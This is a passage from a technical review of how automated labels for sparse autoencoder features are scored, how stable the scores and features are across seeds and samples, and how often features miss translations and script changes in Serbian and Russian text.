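Fuzzing applies the detection test to individual tokens. The researchers mark some tokens in each text, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The feature fired on the marked tokens in some texts but not in others. The score again runs from 0 to 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

A label can score well on fuzzing if it identifies the right tokens, even if it includes little about their context. One feature fires mostly on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its label, which describes verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. A scorer can tell that a marked "is" fits this label, but the label doesn't help it choose between whole texts, because almost any text contains such a verb.

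The markers also make the task easier. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because in simulation the scorer had to work out which part of the address activates the feature. Across 800 labels, though, fuzzing and simulation scores mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.44 between detection and simulation. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings of 81 labels (0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). But van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing scores unreliable under every pipeline change they tried.

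### Purity and clarity

Purity, from Puri and colleagues, reverses the direction of the test. A model rates how clearly each text expresses the concept in the label: 0 for not at all, 1 for partly and 2 for clearly. The researchers discard the texts rated 1 and rank the rest by the feature's activity. They then compute the average precision,

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of texts above threshold $j$ that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all the concept's texts that lie above it. Suppose there are four texts, and the first, second and fourth in the ranking express the concept. Precision at those three places is 1, 1 and 0.75, and each adds a third to recall, so purity is $(1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 \approx 0.92$.

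Purity ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a feature fires strongly on unrelated texts. A feature that fired at random would score roughly the share of rated texts that express the concept, so a purity of 0.7 is close to chance if 70% of them do. Purity also falls when a feature misses a relevant text. For example, a Korean text about the bridge with no activity would rank near the bottom and lower the score, but only if the sample included it.

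Simulation scores do not capture what purity measures. Among the Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons that Puri and colleagues studied, the 10% whose labels had the highest simulation scores had lower purity than the full sample.

They also propose clarity, the score that comes closest to testing whether a feature responds whenever its concept is present. A model writes new texts from the label alone, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more than random texts do. The score is $|2 \cdot \mathrm{AUC} - 1|$, so guessing gives about 0 and perfect separation gives 1. A related score, responsiveness, uses the same formula on the natural texts rated for purity. One feature responded to the idiom "under someone's belt" but was labelled "belt". Texts written from that label were mostly about ordinary belts and did not activate the feature, so clarity was low, although responsiveness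 and purity were high.

Labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of features, had an average clarity of only 0.43 in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary with 16,000 features and 0.29 in one with 65,000. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes each feature harder to describe precisely. A low clarity score may reflect a poor label or an insensitive feature. If the model writes its texts only in English, a high score is not evidence that the label works for Korean text. Asking it to write in Korean as well would be a small change to the method.

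### Surprisal, embedding and intervention scores

Paulo and colleagues propose three more scores. Surprisal measures how much a label helps a language model to predict a text. For a text $x$ and label $z$, the gain is

$$V(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$$

where $\tilde z$ is the uninformative label "Various unrelated sentences". The score is the AUC when this gain serves to separate activating texts from the rest. It rewards labels that make activating texts easier to predict, but it depends on how well the scorer uses the label, and it agreed with simulation less than any other score did (0.15).

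Embedding scoring uses the label as a search query. A small model turns the label and each text into vectors, and their cosine similarity is used to separate the two groups of texts, again with AUC as the score. This method takes the least compute and works best for features that follow a topic. It fails for a feature that fires on "plus" and similar words, whose label scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because sentences that contain "plus" have little else in common. On texts in many languages, the score would also depend on how well the embedding model matches an English label to, for example, a Korean sentence.

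The intervention score measures a feature's effect on the output. The researchers steer the feature, let the model continue a prompt, and ask how much more likely the label becomes, given the new text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\bigr]$$

The score is zero if steering doesn't make the label more likely, and it has no fixed maximum. Very strong steering can make a model repeat the same words, which are easy to label, so Paulo and colleagues compare features only at equal steering strength. They measure strength by how much steering changes the next-token probabilities. Some features do well on this score and poorly on the others. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was 0.6.

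Puri and colleagues measure a similar effect, which they call faithfulness. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations that express the concept with the feature switched off, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any steering strength, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

A rise from 10% to 28% gives $0.18/0.9 = 0.2$. SAE features averaged about 0.17 in the researchers' main comparisons. Both measures apply only to the kind of prompt the researchers use, so an effect on English prompts may not carry over to Korean ones.

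The table compares the main scores. Paulo and colleagues estimated the costs for 100 texts per feature, with Llama 70B as the scorer for the first three scores.

| Score | What the test uses | Range | Chance level | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicted activity at each token | −1 to 1 | 0 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | Yes or no for each text | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | $588 |
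| Fuzzing | Yes or no for marked tokens | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | $676 |
| Embedding | Similarity of text and label | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | About $50 |
| Surprisal | Gain in predicting the text | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | No estimate |
| Purity | Rated texts, ranked by activity | 0 to 1 | Share of texts with the concept | No estimate |
| Intervention | Gain in the label's probability | No fixed limits | 0 | No estimate |

The lower simulation cost requires access to the scorer's probabilities for every token in the prompt, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't offer.

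### Labels from outputs and weights

A label need not come from activating texts at all. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of labeling a feature by what it promotes. The first multiplies the feature direction $d_i$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

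$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before this step. The explainer then writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The second method steers the feature on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

One test checked whether a label described a feature's effect on the model's output. A judge read three sets of generated text, only one of which came from steering the labelled feature, and chose the set that matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For SAE features in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, labels based on the texts that activated the feature most strongly passed 49% of the time, and labels based on the unembedding matrix passed 57%. A second test checked whether a label described what activates the feature. It was lenient, because a label could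 pass if the feature fired on just one of five sentences written from the label. Labels based only on the texts that activated the feature most strongly passed 57% of the time, and labels that also used the tokens the feature promotes passed 67%.

A feature's input and output labels often describe different things. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two by hand for 100 features and found them similar in 41%. In 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. In another 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear relation. One feature, for example, fires on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

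The researchers also used output labels to write prompts for SAE features that seemed dead because they had never fired on the reference corpus. These prompts activated 62% of such features in the residual stream and 9% in MLP layers. For many of them, one token after the start-of-text marker was enough. A feature that seems dead on an English corpus might therefore respond to another language, although the researchers did not test this.

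Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare the encoder's weights with the model's token vectors to find which tokens should activate a feature, and use the unembedding matrix to find which tokens it promotes. Their method uses neither texts nor an explainer. They count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged over layers, about a quarter of features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B were semantic when judged by the tokens they promote. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a matched non-semantic feature did.

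Some of these token lists contain words from several languages, even though the method uses no multilingual corpus. In Gemma-2-9B, one feature promotes "your" together with words for "your" or "you" in Thai, Lithuanian and Korean. Another promotes "positive" along with its Spanish and German forms. These lists are direct evidence of which tokens the weights promote, but they don't show that the first feature fires on Korean text. The spelling test is also biased against such features, because translations in different scripts share no letters. A feature that promoted "bridge" in ten scripts might fail the test, so the method could undercount the most multilingual features.

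### Several labels for one feature

A single label may be too simple for a feature that fires on several things. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a feature's activity, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model label each cluster. The average similarity of the five labels measures how unified the feature is. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) replaces free-text labels with labels written in a structured language.

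PRISM's gains are much clearer for neurons than for SAE features. On neurons of GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels reached an AUC of 0.85, against 0.64 for the single labels from Bills and colleagues. Part of that gain comes from picking the best of five, since the best of five labels borrowed at random from other features reached 0.65. On SAE features for GPT-2 Small, PRISM's best label only matched the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues (0.57 each), and on SAE features for Gemma it scored slightly lower (0.54 against 0.58).

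These experiments used the English part of C4, a web corpus, so the clusters could not show whether a feature covers a concept in several languages. With multilingual text, the clusters might separate by language rather than by concept. A single feature for bridges could then get the labels "bridges in Korean" and "bridges in Greek", and a similarity score that gave weight to the language names would understate how consistent the feature is.

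## Whether scores and features survive a repeat

Suppose a feature's label scores 0.65 on English texts and 0.55 on Korean ones. The feature may behave differently in Korean, but if the label also scores 0.55 on a second batch of English texts, the gap may come only from the choice of texts. Similarly, if training the SAE again produces different features, a finding about one of them may reflect a single training run rather than the language model.

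### Repeating the scoring

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change when researchers alter the scoring procedure but keep the features fixed. They used SAEs for two models: Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss model trained on several languages. They scored between 100 and 267 features per condition with simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, and varied one choice at a time:

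- Corpus: the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub.
- Draw: five random selections of ten texts from the 100 that activate a feature most strongly.
- Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- Wording: the original label and three paraphrases of it.

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. The researchers summarized the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

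$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of typical scores across features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score from repeat to repeat. An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time, and an ICC of 0 means one score for a feature gives no information about its next score. The researchers follow the convention that values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good.

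The ICC depends on how much the features' scores differ from each other as well as on the noise. If the features' typical scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and repeat scores for one feature have a standard deviation of 0.1, the ICC is $0.04/(0.04+0.01) = 0.8$. If the typical scores have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the same noise gives an ICC of $0.0025/(0.0025+0.01) = 0.2$.

Each cell of the table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

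| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording the label made little difference to simulation and detection scores. Changing the texts changed every score a lot, and simulation scores from different draws of texts were practically unrelated. The estimate can fall slightly below zero because the calculation subtracts the noise from the observed spread between features. Fuzzing scores repeated poorly in every row. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which might have raised the values in the last row, but paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini gave similar values for simulation (0.80) and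 detection (0.87).

For one Pythia feature that responds to algebra, three of five draws produced the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Because the label was the same, the researchers attribute the difference to the texts used for scoring. Checking that labels agree would not reveal this variation.

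Part of the instability may come from the small size of these tests. Detection used ten activating texts and ten others, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, about the standard deviation of detection scores across features in the draw experiment. The algebra feature scored 0.65 on detection in all five draws, so a low ICC for detection partly reflects how little the features' scores differ. The printed simulation prompt calls for one number per text, although the paper describes a prediction for every token. A correlation over a few texts is bound to be noisy.

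### Averages, rankings and architectures

Average scores hide much of this. Across the four corpora, Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69, and its average simulation score between 0.57 and 0.71. The ranking of features changed far more. To measure the change in ranking, the researchers took the ten highest-scoring features under each of two conditions and calculated lift, which is the Jaccard overlap of the two sets divided by the overlap expected by chance. A lift of 1 means no more overlap than chance would give.

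For simulation on Pythia, lift was 0.68 across corpora and 0.82 across draws, so the top ten features in one condition did not predict the top ten in another. Across wordings, lift was 28 for simulation and 43 for detection, the latter meaning that about nine of the ten features were the same. But when the explainer changed, only one of Pythia's top ten features by detection stayed in the top ten, even though the ICC was 0.75. Someone who picks the best-scoring features for closer study could therefore get a different set with another explainer. Tied scores probably contribute, since detection scores move in steps of 0.05.

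Some averages also varied between draws. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. Averages over more than 200 features should barely change if each feature's errors are independent. On Apertus, the five draws had nearly the same averages as on Pythia, in the same order. Something in each draw seems to have shifted all features' scores together, which lowers the ICC but does not affect how the features rank. The near-chance rankings are therefore better evidence than the ICC that individual features' scores are unstable.

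Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three types of SAE and estimated how much each source contributes to the variation. The four pipeline choices together contributed more than SAE architecture for every score on both models. For simulation on Pythia, the shares in their table are 50% for the draw, 38% for the corpus and 2% for the architecture. The architecture's largest share was 15%, for detection on Apertus (11% in the paper's text). The comparison favors the pipeline choices because it sets four of them against one and includes a corpus of computer code. But the draw alone still contributed more than the architecture in every case, though only narrowly for detection on Apertus. If two papers report different scores for two types of SAE, the cause may be the texts they used.

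The study covers one layer per model and one scorer, and the researchers do not claim that the result holds for others.

### Noise or specialization

Van der Ben and colleagues point out that a low ICC across corpora is ambiguous. A feature that scores well on Wikipedia and badly on code may be specialized, in which case the test is working. One Pythia feature got a label about products and services on the Pile and scored 0.81 on simulation. On Wikipedia its label was about disclosures and directives, and it scored 0.44. This could be a feature for commercial text that rarely activates on encyclopedia text, or the label could be bad because it was based on an unlucky sample of texts. Another feature got a label about bacterial infection on the Pile and one about computer viruses on code, yet its simulation score stayed between 0.69 and 0.88. It may represent a broader idea of infection that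 covers both.

Specialization is a less convincing explanation when the Pile and C4 disagree, because both consist largely of general web text. A feature for product descriptions should activate on similar text in each. The researchers report poor agreement between these two corpora as well, and conclude that the sampling of texts adds noise. They give a top-ten lift of 0.68 for the pair, but their table lists 0.68 as Pythia's average over all pairs of corpora. Specialization could still explain some of the disagreement, since the Pile also contains code, court opinions and scientific papers.

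Any disagreement between corpora includes noise from drawing new texts, and repeated draws from a single corpus isolate that noise. For simulation, scores agreed no better across draws from the Pile than across different corpora, so there is no extra disagreement for specialization to explain. This comparison is rough, because the corpus experiment used the ten strongest texts rather than a random ten from the top 100. Across languages, too, a gap between English and Korean scores is informative only if it exceeds the gap between two batches of English. Yoo and colleagues made this kind of check, comparing two English runs before interpreting the difference between English and Swahili.

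The corpus affects which features receive labels and scores. In samples of 10,000 short texts, 258 of the Pythia features fired at least once on the Pile but only 215 on Wikipedia. With a Korean corpus, features that never fire on Korean would receive no score, and the average score of the rest could look as good as in English.

### Training the SAE again

An SAE starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed, on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M and the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Since an SAE's features have no fixed order, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors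 and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, an average of about 35% of each SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The unshared features tended to fire rarely.

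A feature with a good label won't necessarily recur in another SAE. Shared features had higher detection scores on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One, labeled as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87, yet its similarity to the feature matched to it in the other SAE was only 0.10.

Earlier work had suggested more stability. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, based on two seeds. Paulo and Belrose attribute much of the difference to the earlier SAEs being smaller and using ReLU. In their own tests, ReLU SAEs were also more stable than TopK ones. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

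Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with 96 TopK SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the model, layer and dictionary size differ and this test didn't compare encoders.

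Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none. In the table, a feature is stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. All three SAEs have about 60 active features per token.

| SAE type | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
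| TopK | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

Even with 10 billion training tokens, about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable. These features matter less to the model. Removing them did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable features, a ratio chosen to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire. The labels of unstable features also tended to describe spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels and in 11% of those for stable features.

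An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different seeds lie in much the same subspace, a region with fewer dimensions than the full activation. The earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane shows how this can happen. If a second SAE learns the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees, each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest match, so the cosine similarity is 0.5 and no feature counts as shared. Yet both SAEs can rebuild every point in the plane with at most two active features. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data, but they don't claim it explains every unstable feature.

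Theory also gives reason to expect such differences. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified SAE's best solution is unique and recovers the true features when those features are extremely sparse, meaning that two are almost never present at once. Otherwise recovery can fail. For example, when the three concepts in the plane have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE gives 0.3, 0 and 0, losing two of them.

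Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features would recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Scores for automatic labels did not rise consistently with more data and sometimes fell.

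These results matter for consistency because one dictionary might have a single feature for bridges in every language, while another trained on the same activations might have a separate one for each language. Neither seed study tested this, since both compared feature directions and not whether features fire on translations. Features for languages with little text may be the least likely to recur, because they fire rarely and rare features recur less often. As one remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the most reproducible features of many SAEs. After brief further training, it rebuilt activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. In a related approach, *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) makes different language models share one dictionary from the start.

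### Scoring features of an untrained model

A second control tests whether features score well even when the language model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of them with random weights. One version used the weights from before training began. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the token vectors. They also ran the trained model on meaningless input, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

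They then labeled 100 features per SAE and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. The trained and randomized models got similar scores in many settings, especially among the larger models, while the meaningless input gave scores near chance. So labels can score high without a trained model, but only if each token has a consistent vector.

The likely reason is that a random network still preserves which token it received. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one feature fired on the word "trainers" whether it meant coaches, medical training equipment or sports shoes. A label that names the word makes such a feature easy to predict, but the feature responds to the string of letters, so there is no reason to expect it to fire on a translation.

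A different measure did separate the models. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of the tokens on which a feature fires,

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_v \log \pi_v$$

where $\pi_v$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token $v$. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8 \approx 2.1$. In the trained models entropy rose in later layers, and some features combined high entropy with a high score. In the randomized models it tended to stay low. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, since a feature that fires on unrelated words also has high entropy.

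Heap and colleagues conclude that average label scores don't prove that SAEs find anything in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing there. They cite earlier work in which label scores did distinguish trained from random one-layer models, and in which SAEs found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether features recur across seeds. On a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, although detection scores could remain high. The seed test therefore detected a failure that the label scores missed.

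Even on a trained model, much of an SAE can stay random with little effect on its scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B while holding parts of them at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, though this comparison rests on single training runs. They also tested four SAE types on artificial data, where the true features are known. Under realistic conditions, three of the four explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent.

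### What a score needs beside it

Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the corpus, the number of activating texts and how they were chosen, the number of draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. They suggest minimums of 0.5 for the ICC and 2 for the top-ranked lift. For a claim about two languages, researchers should repeat the draws in each language separately, since the noise may differ between them.

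The test must also be large enough to detect the gap. Suppose the scorer accepts three of ten activating texts in English and one of ten in Korean, and correctly rejects every non-activating text. The detection scores are 0.65 and 0.55. If the true acceptance rate is 20% in both languages, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.10. With 100 activating texts per language, the standard deviation falls to about 0.03, and the same gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

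To support a claim about the language model rather than one SAE, researchers should also train several SAEs from different seeds and look for the same pattern in each. The individual features don't have to match, because different SAEs can divide the same subspace differently. Running the same test on a randomized model gives a baseline. If features there also fire on both an English sentence and its translation, the cause may be a name, number or punctuation mark that appears in both.

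The English-only feature from the detection example could still pass these checks by getting the same high score on every English sample and recurring with every seed. Showing that it responds only to English requires texts with the same content in both languages.

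## The same content in different languages, scripts and wordings

A text and its translation have different words and tokens, often a different word order, and sometimes a slightly different meaning. Any of these differences could be why a feature fires on an English sentence but not on its Korean translation. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script, so an experimenter can change only the writing system.

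People in Serbia use both a Cyrillic and a Latin alphabet, and each of the 30 letters in one has a counterpart in the other. The word for "bridge" is "мост" in Cyrillic and "most" in Latin. A short program can convert a Cyrillic sentence into Latin letters without changing its words, grammar or meaning, but the language model receives almost entirely different tokens. Both versions are natural text, whereas most languages don't have a second alphabet in everyday use. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that writing other languages in Latin letters activates largely different features than their usual script does, but models see little such text in training, so its unfamiliarity may matter as much as the script.

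### Thirty sentences in two alphabets

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, March 2026) is a small study of 30 sets of three short sentences: an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Each set was written in English, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic. Karne ran the sentences through five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and recorded which of an SAE's 65,536 features fired on the last token of each sentence.

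To compare two sentences, Karne used the Jaccard overlap of their active features:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The numerator is the number of features active on both sentences, and the denominator is the number active on at least one. If each sentence activates 15 features and they share 10, then 20 different features are active in all, and the overlap is $10/20 = 0.5$. If each sentence activates $n$ features and the overlap is $J$, they share $2nJ/(1+J)$ features.

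The active features for the same Serbian sentence in the two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58, against 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Rewording a sentence within one script gave an overlap of 0.54, so changing the script altered the active features slightly less than changing the words did. A sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other still overlapped by 0.47. Such pairs must be rare in training text, so the model having seen the same sentences in both scripts probably doesn't fully explain the overlap.

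Overlap across scripts rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while overlap between unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. Most of the overlap in the smallest model therefore did not depend on the sentences' meaning.

### Changing one property at a time

In June, Karne (2026) repeated the comparison with more and better texts in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. The 300 original sentences come from FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated news, educational and travel texts. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Each version comes with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which makes $300 \times 4 \times 3 = 3{,}600$ texts.

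Claude wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers per language then checked whether each paraphrase kept the meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 96% of the English ones, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest.

Karne gave the texts to Gemma-3-27B and recorded the features active on the last token at every layer, using public SAEs with 16,384 features. These SAEs have roughly 10 to 20 active features per token, so the last column of the table assumes 15.

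| What changes | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Features in common, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic, Serbian Latin | 0.73 | About 13 |
| Wording | English, English paraphrase | 0.63 | About 12 |
| Language | Serbian, Russian (both Cyrillic) | 0.50 | 10 |
| Script, wording and language | English, Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | About 8 |
| All of these and the content | English, unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 3 or 4 |

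An overlap of 0.39 means that more than half of the features active on an English sentence are also active on a Russian paraphrase of it. The number of active features varies by layer. At layer 31, an average of 22.4 features were active, so the same overlap would mean that the two sentences share 12 or 13 features.

The 0.13 baseline applies only to the comparison between English and Russian. Unrelated sentences overlap more when they share a language. In the March study, the average overlap was 0.25 for two unrelated English sentences and 0.19 for an unrelated English and Serbian pair.

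The order in the table stayed the same when Karne used SAEs with 262,000 features, SAEs with more active features per token, and smaller Gemma models. A test on Llama 3.1 8B gave broadly similar results. But larger SAEs lowered all the overlaps, and in Llama the overlap between scripts was 0.48 instead of 0.73. A figure such as 0.39 therefore depends on both the model and the SAE.

Overlap also depends on the layer. When script, wording and language all changed, it peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined. Overlap between the two Serbian scripts stayed high until it dropped sharply shortly before the output. This may be because the model's next word has to be in one script or the other. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, found a similar pattern without SAEs when they compared Hindi and Arabic sentences in their native scripts with versions in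 Latin letters. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could barely identify the script from the activations, but in later layers it was almost always right.

### How often features miss a translation

Overlap describes a whole set of features. Someone who monitors a model usually relies on one feature and its label, so Karne also tested features individually:

1. Find a feature that fires on both an English original and the Russian paraphrase of the same sentence. The two texts differ in script, language and wording, so the feature probably responds to something in the content.
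2. Look up its label on Neuronpedia, which offers labels for four of the layers.
3. Ask a language model whether the label describes content, and discard labels about spelling, formatting or a particular language. This step removed a third of the labels.
4. Check whether the feature also fires on other versions of the sentence.

The unit of the test is a pair of one feature and one sentence. The miss rate for a version, such as Serbian Latin, is the share of pairs in which the feature doesn't fire on that version:

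$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the feature stays inactive}}{\text{all pairs in the test}}$$

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Serbian average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 21.0% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 21.5% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 24.1% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 30.1% |

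At layer 53, the test had 1,392 pairs. The features did not fire on about 100 of the English paraphrases, 357 of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 482 of the Cyrillic versions. One feature at layer 16, labeled "airport", fired on a sentence about Timbuktu and its airport in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The reverse also happens. A feature for banks fired on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about the only bank on some islands, but not on the Serbian Latin version.

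The script difference is the cleanest result in the study because the two versions have the same words. There was no clear difference at layer 16, but at layer 53 features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, with a 95% interval of 1.23 to 1.48. The ratio was almost the same with labels from another language model, and features missed Cyrillic more often in every group of topics that Karne compared, including politics, science and travel.

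Features missed Serbian more often in smaller models. In the last layer tested, with all labels from the same labeler, the miss rate was 54% in the 1-billion-parameter model, 33% in the 12-billion one and 26% in the 27-billion one. This fits the March finding that larger models keep more features across scripts. Karne ran the miss-rate test only on Gemma models.

Miss rates rise with depth partly because the early features fire more readily on any sentence, related or not. At layer 16 they missed about 77% of unrelated sentences, and at layer 53 about 95%. Dividing each miss rate by the rate for unrelated sentences in the same variant roughly corrects for this. The corrected rate for Serbian Latin is 27% at both layers, while the rate for Cyrillic rises from 27% to 36%. This suggests that the growing problem in late layers comes mainly from the change of script, though the rates for unrelated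 sentences at layer 16 are uncertain.

### Why the gap between languages is an upper bound

Karne warns that the measured difference between Serbian and the other languages is an upper bound. Features were tested only if they had already fired on the English original and the Russian paraphrase. That made them more likely to fire on the English paraphrase and the Russian original too, since these are different wordings of the texts used to select them. Neither Serbian version was used to select features, so comparing Serbian with English exaggerates the effect of language.

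The selected features are a favorable sample, at least for English. Their miss rate was only 7% to 15%, while an overlap of 0.63 between an English sentence and its paraphrase means that about 23% of all the features active on the sentence don't fire on the paraphrase.

However, these figures may be too optimistic for someone who finds a feature by reading English texts. The Serbian miss rate of 30% covers only features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. By the same calculation, about 44% of the features active on an English sentence don't fire on the Russian paraphrase, and the selection removed all of them. A feature that responds to bridges only in English, for example, would not have been tested.

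The comparison between the Serbian scripts has this problem to a lesser degree, if at all. Serbian Latin shares its letters with the English text used for selection, and Serbian Cyrillic shares most of its letters with the Russian text. Karne treats neither script as having an advantage. If the Russian text did help Cyrillic, Cyrillic still had the higher miss rate.

### What a miss means

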